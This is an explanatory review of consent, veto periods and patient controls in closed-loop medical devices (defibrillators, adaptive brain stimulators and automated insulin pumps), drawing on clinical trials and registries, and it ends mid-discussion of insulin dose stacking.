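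Doctors' recommendations strongly influence patients' decisions. *The development of a decision aid for shared decision making* reports interviews with ten Dutch patients, half of whom said that they had had no choice or had trusted their doctor's advice. All three who had already survived a dangerous heart rhythm described the decision as one between life and death, while four of the seven with a preventive device thought of it as extra insurance. *Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators in Poland Compared with other European Countries*, which reports a larger survey, suggests that patients can feel well informed without taking part in the decision. Almost 80% of Polish patients felt well informed, compared with almost 70% in the other countries, but only 49.5% of Polish patients had been actively involved in the decision, compared with 54.0% elsewhere.

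A patient can make a considered choice to leave the decision to a doctor, but doing so is harder to defend when the patient did not know there was a decision to make. Yilmaz and colleagues cite earlier work in which more than half of patients who had already had their ICD replaced did not know they could have declined. Timing is part of the problem. The Australian patients said they were overwhelmed by the amount of information they received around the time of the implant and struggled to retain it, which is a reason to go over the six questions again some weeks later.

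### When the patient has to take part

An ICD can deliver a correctly timed shock even if the patient completely misunderstands the device, but automated insulin delivery requires more of its users. The FDA's 2023 conditions for Tidepool Loop, which Innolitics reproduces, exclude anyone who cannot notice alerts and alarms because of a physical limitation, cannot monitor glucose as recommended, or cannot stay in contact with a clinician. A summary of the contraindications also lists people who cannot follow the instructions. Users must also not inject or inhale insulin while the pump is running, because the app has no information about those doses and may deliver too much insulin.

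These are safety conditions, and the FDA does not present them as a test of consent, but they change what a patient is agreeing to. Someone who accepts an insulin system accepts its doses and must also keep meeting these conditions for as long as the treatment lasts. A person may fully understand the system and want it, yet be unable to accept it on these terms because they cannot hear the alarm. Someone who can meet the conditions at 50 may be unable to at 75, even if they still want the device.

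Another person can sometimes manage the alarms for a patient who can't. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop for children as young as six, whose parents presumably answer most of the alarms. An adult who lives alone may have nobody to do that. The exclusions seem hardest to justify for these adults, since they may not manage manual insulin very well either, and they have no automated alternative under the label.

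The FDA also requires a training plan for the users and prescribers of such controllers. The plan may need to cover when not to use the device, how it differs from similar treatments and which patients are suitable. Patients would want to know much of this before consenting, so it would be more useful then than after the pump has arrived.

### Autonomy and accountability

Even a well-informed patient may be unsure who is responsible for a wrong action. Kellmeyer and colleagues argue that closed-loop devices unsettle both autonomy and accountability. They tie personal autonomy to a person's experience that their actions match their motives. A device has "system autonomy" to the extent that its engineers cannot fully predict it and its users cannot fully control it. On this view, an implant that gives a preset pulse whenever it detects a seizure pattern has no system autonomy, while one that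 learns from the patient's brain signals and works out its own responses has some. Patients may have less say in their treatment as the device makes more of the decisions.

Kellmeyer and colleagues think that the brain-computer interfaces of the time mostly strengthened autonomy, for example by letting a paralysed person spell out words, even if an algorithm helps to choose the letters. They worry more about devices that act without telling the patient. Suppose an epilepsy implant shows the risk of a seizure as a traffic light. A woman who sees it turn red can get off her bicycle. She has more control than someone whose implant works silently, but people may also blame her if she ignores the light and causes an accident. The patient with the silent implant bears some responsibility for having consented to it, but none for a particular seizure that it misses. It is then unclear whether the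 programmer, the company or the regulator should answer for the harm, which Kellmeyer and colleagues call an accountability gap.

Their main present-day example is the ICD, whose patients have no say over a false shock. But an ICD follows preset rules, so by their own definition it has little or no autonomy. The gap must therefore have a cause other than unpredictable software, and more predictable algorithms would not close it. The gap arises because several parties each set part of the policy and none of them is watching when the device acts.

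They also hold that if doctors withhold information a patient needs in order to keep consenting, the treatment is no longer morally justified. Taken strictly, this demanding standard would count against many ICD implants, judging by how little the Dutch patients knew. But those patients had received counselling, and some may have been happy to leave the details to their doctors.

*Closed-Loop Medical Devices Might Reduce Iatrogenic Loss of Autonomous Action Selection* (2017), a short published reply, considers the side effects of existing treatment ("iatrogenic" means caused by treatment). It cites studies in which constant stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a common target in Parkinson's disease, made patients more impulsive or less able to hold back a response. A closed-loop device might do less of this damage if it stimulates only when necessary. The comparison is fair because most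 people considering aDBS would otherwise have constant stimulation, rather than no stimulation.

We don't yet know whether aDBS delivers this benefit. ADAPT-PD, the largest trial, measured movement, voice, sleep and quality of life, but Stanslaski and colleagues list no test of impulse control among its outcomes. The reduction in stimulation was also modest, with Koeglsperger and colleagues putting the drop in electrical energy at 13% with one threshold and 11% with two.

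### What aDBS researchers worry about

Muñoz and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers who build and test these devices about their concerns. The group included neurologists, surgeons, engineers and trial coordinators, who worked on six disorders including Parkinson's disease, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Thirteen (57%) raised patients' autonomy and control over stimulation, 17 (74%) raised informed consent, and 21 (91%) raised the privacy and security of brain data. One researcher asked whether brain recordings might be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

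The 57% is the share of researchers who discussed the subject after being asked about automatic adjustment, among other things. Some of them thought the problem was manageable. One pointed out that trial participants carry a controller and can switch to conventional stimulation at any time. Another said that patients trust the researchers who set the device. Several worried that patients might have too much control. In treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, the electrodes stimulate part of the brain's reward circuit, so a patient who could turn up the current might misuse it.

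The researchers were concerned about whether patients felt pressured to consent, as well as whether they understood what they were consenting to. People who have run out of other treatments may feel that they cannot refuse a trial, especially when their own doctor is running it. One interviewee suggested that the device could warn the patient before turning itself down and let the patient overrule it.

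The sample is small, 78% white and has few participants for any single disorder. Its main weakness as evidence about consent is that it includes no patients. Muñoz and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which most patients on conventional stimulation preferred that their clinicians keep most of the control over the settings. Small studies of people with predictive implants have also had mixed results. *Narrative Devices* describes interviews with six epilepsy patients whose implants warned them of seizures. Only two reported experiences that amounted to a changed sense of self.

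### Shared autonomy

In 2015, the philosopher Frederic Gilbert proposed a way to describe consent to implants that predict seizures and treat them. As Richter (2026) explains it in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, the patient would consent once, at the start, rather than before each activation. The device then acts by itself, and the patient keeps the right to disengage from it at any time. Richter calls this a kind of shared autonomy, a phrase he takes from Kellmeyer and colleagues.

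But he thinks the phrase generally obscures what is being shared. When Kellmeyer and colleagues use it for a spelling device, he objects that the device only assists the patient and does not decide anything in the relevant sense. He prefers to separate three levels of autonomy. Operational autonomy is the freedom to choose means to a given end. Strategic autonomy is the freedom to choose or rank ends within a general goal. Moral autonomy, which he reserves for people, involves recognising a principle as one's own reason for acting. Patients may delegate the first two if this preserves or increases their own autonomy. For strategic decisions, he adds that the patient must be able to understand, assess, challenge or interrupt what the device does.

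On this scheme, an insulin pump that picks doses to reach a target set by its wearer is operational. Richter's example of a strategic device is a stimulator for depression that detects low mood and corrects it. If the patient is at a funeral, her sadness is appropriate, but the stimulator has no information about the event. Asking her before each change would protect her, though Richter admits that asking several times a day would be impractical.

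The distinction helps because it ties the amount of explanation a patient needs to the kind of decision they delegate. A patient can let the device choose a dose while knowing little about its algorithm, but needs a much fuller discussion before letting it judge when sadness is excessive.

The right to disengage is valuable to a patient who is awake and holding the controller, but Richter's levels do not make it usable by someone unconscious in ventricular fibrillation. That person's treatment has to rest entirely on the consent they gave beforehand.

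### Choosing after trying the device

Patients can't try an ICD shock before deciding whether to have the implant, but people who already have a suitable brain stimulator can try adaptive stimulation and return to their previous settings if they dislike it. They can learn from experience what a leaflet can't convey. ADAPT-PD shows what happens when patients choose this way.

The trial enrolled 68 people with Parkinson's disease who were stable on constant stimulation and medication. Of these, 45 were evaluated in at least one adaptive mode. Forty were evaluated in the two-threshold mode and 35 in the one-threshold mode, so 30 tried both (40 + 35 − 45). These 30 spent a month in each mode, in random order and without knowing which they had, while their medication stayed the same. Participants could then continue in their preferred mode for about ten months.

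*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports the main results. The neurologist Helen Bronte-Stewart presented the changes in hours and the final choices at a conference. Koeglsperger and colleagues reported the individual outcomes.

| | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Participants evaluated | 35 | 40 |
| Met the trial's goal | 79% | 91% |
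| Average change in good movement per day, against constant stimulation | +0.6 hours (± 3.6) | +1.4 hours (± 3.0) |
| Individuals who did better / worse | 13 / 16 | 22 / 13 |
| Chose this mode for the long term | 17 | 27 |

The goal was lenient. A participant met it by losing less than two hours of good movement a day compared with constant stimulation, a cutoff the investigators set after the fact. The percentages therefore show that adaptive stimulation was seldom much worse. Individual results also varied widely around the averages, and with one threshold, more people got worse than got better.

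The patients' choices did not follow these numbers closely. About 45% preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries recorded fewer good hours on it than on constant stimulation. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that these patients may have valued things the diary missed, such as steadier symptoms or a greater sense of control. In the long-term phase, 66% reported smaller fluctuations in their symptoms and 45% reported fewer side effects, while quality-of-life scores stayed the same. Similarly, six of the eight patients in the Berlin study, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, chose to stay on adaptive stimulation, though only three showed a significant individual improvement in well-being and movement.

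Expectation may also explain why participants stayed on adaptive stimulation. The ADAPT-PD participants did not know which adaptive mode they had, but they knew when they had moved from constant to adaptive stimulation, and people often expect a new treatment to be better. Medtronic also wrote the questionnaire on preference. The trial cannot separate real but unmeasured benefits from the effects of expectation. This matters less for consent than for efficacy, since a patient may reasonably choose the mode that feels better. But the next patient should hear about the diary results as well as how many people stayed on adaptive stimulation.

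The reported figure is 44 out of 45 who stayed, but Cleveland Clinic's *Trial*, an article from one of the participating hospitals, gives 40, the same number Koeglsperger and colleagues list for the follow-up phase. Both counts leave out the 23 people who enrolled but never reached evaluation, some of them probably because they had no usable brain signal. The 44 are 65% of everyone who enrolled. Those who stayed had also all been doing well on implants they already had, so their choices are weak evidence about people with poorly controlled symptoms or people still deciding whether to have brain surgery.

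## Choosing whether to act, wait or ask the patient

An ICD patient consents to settings that include how long a fast rhythm must last before the device treats it. The clinician can program the device to treat almost at once, or to wait and see whether the rhythm ends by itself. A wearable version also has an alarm that gives a conscious patient time to refuse the shock. Large studies exist for all three designs.

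### Acting fast

Early ICDs treated within a few seconds, because ventricular fibrillation stops the circulation and doctors assumed that a longer delay would make more patients faint. *State of the art of ICD programming* (Mastenbroek, Pedersen and colleagues, 2014) describes an early trial in which 12 fast beats out of 16 were enough to trigger treatment. At 200 beats a minute, 12 beats take 3.6 seconds.

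This speed came with many inappropriate shocks. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* (Fleeman and Aleong, 2019) reports that rates reached 13–17% around the time of SCD-HeFT and MADIT II, another large trial of preventive ICDs. The most common cause was atrial fibrillation, a disordered rhythm in the upper chambers that can also make the ventricles beat fast. Other fast rhythms from the upper chambers came next, followed by electrical problems such as a broken wire. So in most cases the device measured the heart rate correctly but misjudged where the rhythm came from.

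It is less clear how much lasting damage these shocks do. In one group of patients that Fleeman and Aleong cite, a single inappropriate shock was associated with 1.6 times the risk of death, and five shocks with 3.7 times the risk. But a study of 1,411 patients found higher mortality only after shocks for atrial fibrillation, not after those caused by a faulty wire. If the current itself were killing people, both kinds of shock should have raised mortality, so the patients with atrial fibrillation may simply have been sicker. Even so, inappropriate shocks often lead to further procedures. In another study, about half of the patients had their coronary arteries imaged after one.

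Fast programming also produced treatments that were correct but unnecessary. Mastenbroek and colleagues note that in MADIT II and SCD-HeFT, appropriate treatments in the ICD groups outnumbered sudden cardiac arrests in the control groups by two or three to one. The trials assigned ICDs at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of deadly rhythms. Many of the rhythms the ICDs treated would presumably have ended harmlessly without treatment.

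### Waiting

MADIT-RIT compared conventional programming with two more restrictive approaches to delivering therapy in 1,500 patients with preventive ICDs. The settings below come from the American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012). The hazard ratios are relative to the conventional group, so 0.21 means a 79% lower risk.

| | Conventional (514 patients) | High-rate (500) | Delayed (486) |
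|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 beats a minute | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Record only | Treat after 60 seconds |
| 200–249 beats a minute | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |
| Hazard ratio for a first inappropriate therapy | 1 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Hazard ratio for death | 1 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

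If a patient's heart beats 190 times a minute, the conventional device waits about 8 beats before treating the rhythm, and the delayed device waits 190 beats. The high-rate device does not treat it.

About 20% of the conventional group had at least one inappropriate therapy, compared with roughly 5% of each of the other groups. "Therapy" includes pacing as well as shocks, and Mastenbroek and colleagues point out that most of the reduction was in pacing. Appropriate therapies also fell by more than half, which again suggests that devices with conventional settings were treating many real ventricular rhythms that did not need treatment.

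The result on deaths is harder to interpret. The fall was statistically significant in the high-rate group, but the delayed group's 0.56 could have been due to chance. The high-rate group also didn't really test the effect of waiting longer, because its devices waited only 2.5 seconds once the heart passed 200 beats a minute. They differed from conventional devices mainly in not treating slower rhythms.

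The ADVANCE III trial isolated the effect of the delay better. In *Effect of long-detection interval vs standard-detection interval for implantable cardioverter-defibrillators*, Gasparini, Proclemer and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 1,902 patients to one of two detection rules. The standard rule required 18 fast beats out of 24, and the long one required 30 out of 40. At 200 beats a minute, the extra 12 beats take 3.6 seconds.

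That short wait cut treatments from 67 to 42 per 100 patient-years and first inappropriate shocks from 11.6 to 5.1. Deaths hardly differed, at 6.3 with the standard rule and 5.5 with the longer one. The American College of Cardiology's *Avoid Delivering Therapies for Nonsustained Arrhythmias in ICD Patients* (2014) suggests that the different delays in the two trials may explain why only MADIT-RIT found a survival benefit. Chance may also explain part of that benefit. The evidence is therefore strong that waiting reduces unnecessary treatment, but much weaker that it improves survival.

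ADVANCE III gives limited reassurance about fainting. Patients on the long rule fainted from a dangerous rhythm 3.1 times per 100 patient-years, compared with 1.9 on the standard rule. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a threefold increase.

An earlier study, PREPARE, had suggested the same. Its 700 patients had ICDs programmed to treat only rhythms of at least 182 beats a minute that lasted for 30 out of 40 beats. In the first year, 9% of them received a shock, compared with 17% of 689 patients from older trials. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) adds that fainting and untreated sustained rhythms did not increase. However, PREPARE was not randomised, and its devices also tried pacing before shocks and used extra tests to recognise rhythms from the upper chambers, so the reduction in shocks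 cannot be attributed to the delay alone.

In *AHA*, Stuart's news report on MADIT-RIT, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised doctors to wait for certainty before treating. He accepted that ICDs would then miss some important rhythms, but expected better survival overall. *Case report* (Schernthaner, Topf and colleagues, 2022) describes a miss in a 78-year-old with an ICD, who arrived at an emergency department after a long-lasting ventricular rhythm of 171 beats a minute had impaired the circulation. The ICD had not treated the rhythm because the way it began made the tests meant to screen out atrial fibrillation give the wrong result, and an external shock was needed to stop it.

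Long delays have nevertheless entered ordinary practice. Ursaru, Costache and colleagues (2022) report in *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* that their Romanian hospital used MADIT-RIT's delays of 60, 12 and 2.5 seconds together with the 30-beat count from ADVANCE III. A small Dutch study, ENHANCED-ICD, went further and required 60 fast beats out of 80, which takes at least 18 seconds at 200 beats a minute.

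### Why many rhythms end unaided

Waiting works because ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles, is often unstable. It is usually an electrical wave travelling round a loop, often around a scar. The wave continues only if the tissue ahead has recovered when it arrives. If the timing varies from one circuit to the next, the wave may soon reach tissue that has not yet recovered, and the rhythm stops.

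*Machine learning-derived cycle length variability metrics predict spontaneously terminating ventricular tachycardia* (Sau, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) reports how much the timing of beats varied in 69 episodes stored on patients' ICDs. The gaps between the first ten beats had an average standard deviation of 20.1 milliseconds in the 36 episodes that ended by themselves, compared with 11.5 milliseconds in the 33 that the devices treated. The episodes that ended by themselves lasted 5.2 seconds and 16 beats on average. A device that treats after 12 fast beats would therefore have treated many of them, while one that waits for 30 would usually have let them end.

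Several studies found that about a third of episodes end on their own. In the PainFREE Rx II trial, 34% of fast ventricular tachycardias stopped while the device was charging for a shock, which took a median of 3.3 seconds. *RR interval variability in the evaluation of ventricular tachycardia* reports that 31% of 465 episodes ended without therapy, and *Subcutaneous implantable cardioverter-defibrillators* gives 34.4% for ICDs implanted under the skin. The true share is probably higher, because some of the rhythms that devices treated might have ended on their own a few seconds later, and nobody can know which.

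An ICD that could predict which rhythms will end on their own could vary how long it waits before treating. Sau and colleagues trained a model on the first ten beats, and it was right 77% of the time, which they consider too low to withhold treatment in every case. They suggest using it to delay treatment only for the most irregular episodes, particularly the slower ones.

Prediction also leaves out how the patient is doing. Two people with the same heart rate may be in very different states because one has a stronger heart or is lying down. A standard ICD does not measure whether enough blood is reaching the brain, but a patient's response to an alarm is some evidence that it is.

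### Asking the wearer

The wearable cardioverter-defibrillator (WCD) is a vest for people whose risk of a dangerous heart rhythm may be temporary, for example after a heart attack. It detects the heartbeat through electrodes on the skin. Before a shock, it gives the wearer a veto period, which is the time after a device's warning when the patient can stop it from acting.

Kovacs, Burri and colleagues (2021), in *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators*, describe the sequence in the LifeVest, the most widely studied model:

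1. The vest takes 5 to 6 seconds to recognise a fast rhythm and another 10 to confirm it. The usual thresholds are 150 beats a minute for ventricular tachycardia and 200 for fibrillation.
2. It vibrates silently against the wearer's body.
3. A loud siren follows.
4. A recorded voice warns bystanders that a shock is coming.
5. If the rhythm continues and the wearer has not responded, the vest delivers the shock.

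The wearer can prevent the shock by holding down two buttons at the same time. Someone who faints lets go of them, and the vest continues towards delivering the shock. If the wearer stays conscious and the rhythm persists, the alarms repeat. No response therefore counts as permission, which the wearer gave in advance by agreeing to use the vest.

The veto period also depends on the rhythm. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (Dang, Lacour and colleagues, 2024) reports that their Berlin clinic set a response time of 60 seconds for most patients' ventricular tachycardia and 25 seconds for fibrillation. Wearers get more time in the slower rhythms because they are more likely to be able to respond. In fibrillation, the wearer will usually be unconscious before the siren starts, so the warning only delays the shock. *Prevention of Early Sudden Cardiac Death after Myocardial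 Infarction* (Rohrer, Manninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a median of 35 seconds from the start of the rhythm to the shock.

*Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* (Veltmann, Winter and colleagues, 2020) reports on WEARIT-II-Europe, a registry of 781 patients at 30 German centres. Twenty-two patients used the buttons to stop 47 treatments. Of these, 23 were for fast rhythms from the upper chambers, where a shock would have been inappropriate. The other 24, in 12 patients, were for sustained ventricular tachycardia. The vest had identified that rhythm correctly, and an ICD with fast settings might well have treated it.

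In 13 of the 37 recorded ventricular episodes, the vest delivered an appropriate shock, which ended the rhythm at the first attempt each time. Wearers held off treatment in the other 24 (65%). The vests also delivered 2 inappropriate shocks. Veltmann and colleagues infer that the patients tolerated the untreated rhythms, which then ended by themselves within minutes. De Sensi and colleagues are more cautious, because a registry cannot show what an untreated rhythm would have done in other circumstances.

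A veto also reflects only the patient's condition at that moment. A 34-year-old Austrian patient stopped three treatments for a ventricular rhythm of about 200 beats a minute and then went into intensive care. He was awake each time, but he had severe, inoperable heart disease and later died during repeated attacks that doctors could not control.

The buttons work because pressing them shows that the wearer is conscious. Wearers are much worse at judging their own heart rhythm. The Austrian patients could also press the buttons to make a recording whenever they felt symptoms. Of the 617 recordings they made, 614 showed a normal rhythm and none showed a sustained ventricular arrhythmia.

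### Many false alarms, few false shocks

Electrodes on the skin pick up a lot of noise when the wearer moves or the vest fits badly. The Swiss registry that Kovacs and colleagues analysed recorded 10,653 alarms from 456 patients, who wore the vest for an average of two months. In 2,996 of these, the detected rhythm lasted 30 seconds or more, and two investigators reviewed each recording. Only 111 showed a real ventricular rhythm. The share of true alarms was

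111 ÷ 2,996 = 3.7%, or about 1 in 27.

Almost all the rest were noise. The 111 were 1.0% of all 10,653 alarms, but this is a minimum because nobody systematically reviewed the shorter ones. Rohrer and colleagues did review every automatic alarm in their 105 Austrian patients, and judged 67 of 2,788 (2.4%) appropriate.

The alarms were also spread very unevenly among patients. The median Swiss patient had 3 a month, but the mean was 24.4, and about one patient in nine averaged at least one a day. All of these figures come from the LifeVest. Dang and colleagues cite a report of fewer false alarms with a newer vest, the ASSURE.

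Inappropriate shocks were rare by comparison. The Swiss, Austrian and Berlin studies recorded none. VEST, the only randomised trial of the WCD, assigned the vest to 1,524 people who had recently had a heart attack. De Sensi and colleagues report that 9 of them (0.6%) received an inappropriate shock. SCD-PROTECT, a German study, recorded inappropriate shocks in 105 of 19,598 patients (0.5%). The VEST participants had 57,451 alarms in total, about 6,400 for every person who received an inappropriate shock.

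Wearers were only partly responsible for this. In Berlin, they stopped 61% of 3,019 false alarms by hand, pressing the button an average of 1.9 times for each one. The other 39% ended automatically, so much of the protection came from waiting, with wearers handling the alarms that persisted.

That is a lot to ask of someone who is ill, especially at night. Kovacs and colleagues cite a small study in which 48% of wearers had disturbed sleep and 29% feared a shock. Yet frequent alarms did not reduce average wear time among Swiss patients. Those with three or more alarms a month wore the vest for 20.8 hours a day, and the others for 20.7. But averages may not show the few people who give up. One Berlin patient stopped wearing the vest because of frequent false alarms and then suffered sudden cardiac death.

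The vest can help people only while they wear it. VEST did not show a significant reduction in deaths from dangerous rhythms, and only 12 of the 48 people who died in the vest group were wearing it at the time of death or of the event that led to it. Poor use may explain the result, but this is uncertain. The Austrian patients wore theirs for a median of 23.5 hours a day, compared with 18 in VEST, and died of dangerous rhythms at about the same rate.

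### Why bystanders must not press the buttons

A relative who hears the siren may try to help by silencing it. This is dangerous if the wearer is unconscious, because the vest treats a button press as a sign that the wearer is awake and withholds the shock, even though the wearer's heart may have stopped pumping. Only the wearer should press the buttons, and the wearer should teach the people at home to leave them alone even when the alarm seems false. Bystanders should also avoid touching the wearer when the recorded voice announces a shock.

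### A phone-based veto for implanted defibrillators

People with an ordinary ICD have no such buttons, although clinicians can suspend shocks with a magnet. Cardiologists in Groningen have proposed giving patients a veto through their phone or smartwatch. The app described in *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* (Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues, 2023) would sound an alarm when the ICD was about to pace or shock. A patient who felt well enough could tap a button to withhold the treatment. If nobody tapped, the ICD would go ahead.

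One tap would not be enough, since the patient might faint a minute later. Noordman and colleagues suggest, for example, repeating the alert every 10 seconds for the first minute, every minute for the next 9, and every 5 minutes for the following hour. If the rhythm lasted the whole time, the patient would have to answer 27 alerts in 70 minutes. The gaps could be shorter for faster rhythms and weaker hearts. A doctor could also program a timeout, after which the ICD would treat very fast rhythms even if the patient kept refusing, and the phone could call an ambulance automatically.

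The warning might help even patients who did not refuse. Someone on a ladder could climb down, and a driver could pull over. Doctors might also set the ICD to treat slower rhythms that some patients tolerate badly, because patients who felt well could decline.

Noordman and colleagues raise most of the objections themselves. Patients would need the phone or watch within reach at all times, and an alarm could distract a driver at a dangerous moment. Some people would find it frightening to refuse a treatment that might save their life. A criminal might hack the app. A bystander could tap the button, and a fingerprint check would not prevent this, because someone could press an unconscious patient's finger to the screen. Noordman and colleagues suggest voice recognition instead.

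They also argue that a patient who never taps is no worse off than today, since the ICD would treat as usual. But the veto period delays treatment for everyone, including people who have already fainted. The proposal is also less convincing for pacing than for shocks. Pacing ended 73% of fast ventricular tachycardias in PainFREE Rx II, often without the patient feeling much, and being woken by an alarm might be more unpleasant than the treatment. However, pacing occasionally turns a tolerable rhythm into a worse one, which is some reason to let patients veto it.

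The false-alarm figures for the vest may not carry over to an ICD, which records from inside the heart or close to it and so picks up less noise. Better programming has also left fewer inappropriate shocks for a veto to prevent. Noordman and colleagues cite a 7% rate of inappropriate shocks over four years with modern settings, far below the rates in the early trials. Their app was still hypothetical in 2023. They called for a randomised trial comparing patients with and without it, starting with relatively healthy people, and for research into how long the veto period should be.

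### When asking helps

A simple calculation shows what a veto has to achieve. Asking is better than acting at once if

(1 − p) × a × s > p × (b × m + d) + q

where p is the share of alarms in which the patient needs treatment, and s is the harm of an unnecessary shock. Patients stop a fraction a of the unnecessary shocks and, by mistake, a fraction b of the necessary ones. Missing a necessary shock does harm m, and delaying it does harm d. The last term, q, is the average burden of an alarm, including the risk that the patient gives up on the device.

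The Swiss registry gives a rough estimate of p. Only 17 of the 2,996 longer alarms ended in a shock. If those were the only patients who needed one, p is about 0.6%, and there were 175 other alarms for each of them. Suppose that patients stop every unnecessary shock, that delay and alarms do no harm, and that a death is as bad as 10,000 unnecessary shocks. Even with so many false alarms, asking is then worthwhile only if b, the chance that the veto blocks a needed shock, is below 175 ÷ 10,000, or 1.75%.

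This gives three conditions for a useful veto:

- The patient can answer in time. Otherwise a is close to zero, and the alarm brings only delay and annoyance. A wearer who sleeps through the siren has no veto.
- The answer carries information that the device lacks. Pressing the WCD's buttons shows that the wearer is conscious, which keeps b low. If anyone could press them, or if the patient had to diagnose the rhythm, b would be much higher.
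- Silence has a safe meaning. Patients who most need a shock cannot answer, so silence must permit it. If silence meant refusal, b would be close to 1, and no realistic number of prevented shocks could make up for the deaths.

aDBS usually fails the second condition, since patients cannot feel beta power, though a warning before an increase might still help those who notice side effects.

A correction dose of insulin can meet all three conditions while the patient is awake, but here it is safer to treat silence as refusal rather than consent. The 2023 version of Tidepool Loop adjusted basal insulin automatically but asked the user to confirm each correction dose. A user who did not respond got no correction dose, although the basal rate could still rise. The user might know about a planned run or a false reading that the algorithm could not account for. Someone who slept through the request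 might wake with high glucose, which is usually less urgent than a severe low.

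## Giving patients controls they can use

A patient who refuses a dose is using only one kind of control. A closed-loop device can give its user five separate powers:

- Stop treatment completely.
- Request more treatment than the device is delivering.
- Change the target that the device aims for.
- Announce an event, such as a meal or exercise, that the sensor will detect too late or not at all.
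- Leave automatic mode, so that treatment continues at fixed settings.

Stopping the algorithm is easy to confuse with stopping the insulin. An insulin pump in manual mode still delivers insulin all day, so someone whose glucose is falling fast may need to do both.

The table compares three insulin systems with two brain stimulators. Medtronic's Percept implant can run aDBS. NeuroPace's RNS System treats epilepsy by stimulating the brain when it detects activity that may lead to a seizure.

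| | Omnipod 5 | MiniMed 780G | iLet | Percept | RNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Yes, from manual mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | While holding a magnet in place, unless the doctor disables this |
| Request more | Yes, in units of insulin | Only through the dose calculator | No | Within set bounds, if the clinician allows it | No |
| Change the target | 100–150 mg/dL | 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL | 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL | No | No |
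| Announce an event | Meals in grams; exercise | Meals in grams; exercise | Meals by relative size | Only as a note for the clinician | Only as a recording for the doctor |
| Leave automatic mode | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, to a fixed current | No |

An ordinary ICD gives the patient none of these powers, though the wearable version has buttons that hold off a shock.

### Manual controls on insulin systems

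Omnipod 5 and the 780G both have a manual mode, in which the pump follows a basal programme that the user or clinician has entered. That programme may be out of date if the algorithm has been controlling insulin delivery for a year or two. Users don't leave automatic mode often. In *MiniMed 780G™ advanced hybrid closed-loop system performance in Egyptian patients*, users left it about once every two weeks, and the pump left it on its own nearly as often.

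Stopping insulin makes sense when glucose is low, but stopping it for long risks ketoacidosis. A 780G user can suspend all delivery directly, while an Omnipod 5 user has to switch to manual mode first. For exercise, both systems offer a temporary 150 mg/dL target that reduces insulin without stopping it. The target ends at a time the user chooses, so the user doesn't have to remember to resume normal delivery.

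Changing the ordinary glucose target can have a larger effect than it might seem. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for Omnipod 5 includes an early study in which children aged 6 to 13 tried several targets for a few days each. They spent 71.2% of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL with a target of 110, but only 53.5% with a target of 150, a difference of more than four hours a day. Median time below 70 mg/dL was under 1% with either target. The groups had only 11 and 18 children, though teenagers and adults showed a similar but smaller difference.

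The systems differ most in how a user can request more insulin. An Omnipod 5 user can accept the dose the calculator suggests, change it, or enter a number of units without leaving automatic mode. A 780G user who wants to choose the dose has to switch to manual mode, and an iLet user cannot choose it at all.

### Who should choose the dose

The argument for letting users request insulin is that the algorithm's limits sometimes stop it from giving enough. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* lists illness, the days before a period, high-fat meals and growth spurts among the occasions when this happens. Users then have to give correction doses themselves, which, according to the article, adds work and risks low glucose if they overcorrect.

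The iLet's design avoids both drawbacks by taking the decision away from the user. It also suits people who find carbohydrate counting difficult. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports a 13-week trial in 165 children and adolescents, in which those on the iLet gained 10 percentage points of time in range over those on standard care. But a user who sees that the iLet is giving too little insulin can only wait for the algorithm to adapt or, if the target is above 110, lower it.

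Simpler meal announcements lead to less time in range, at least on the 780G. The same review describes a trial in which adolescents either counted carbohydrates or picked one of three fixed amounts. Those who counted spent 80.3% of the time in range, compared with 73.5% for those who picked a fixed amount, a difference of about 1.6 hours a day. Medtronic (2023) reports that automatic corrections made up 29% of insulin in the fixed-amount group and 15% in the counting group, so the algorithm partly compensated for the less precise announcements. For someone who would otherwise not announce meals at all, 73.5% is a good result.

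People also forget to announce meals. Medtronic (2026) found that 71.2% of 780G users on the recommended settings still met the usual goal for time in range on days when they missed a mealtime dose. Medtronic was analyzing its own product, and users on the recommended settings may be more careful than most.

None of this shows which design is best. No randomised trial has compared the commercial systems directly, as Khan, Sivanantham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Real‐world glycaemic outcomes observed with the use of Medtronic 780G, Tandem Control‐IQ*. The iLet trial shows that a system with very few controls can beat standard care, but it doesn't show that the same children would have done worse with more control.

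### When a manual dose meets an automatic one

A user who can request insulin while the algorithm is running may treat the same high reading twice. In the earlier example, a patient at 250 mg/dL needed 2.8 units to reach the target of 110, with each unit lowering glucose by 50 mg/dL. Suppose the algorithm has just delivered 1.8 of those units, but the reading has barely moved. The user sees 250 and asks for a correction.

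If the dose calculator counts only the doses the user requested, it will suggest another 2.8 units. The total of 4.6 units would lower glucose by 230 mg/dL, to 20. If the calculator also counts the algorithm's 1.8 units as insulin on board, it will suggest 1 unit, and glucose will settle at 110.

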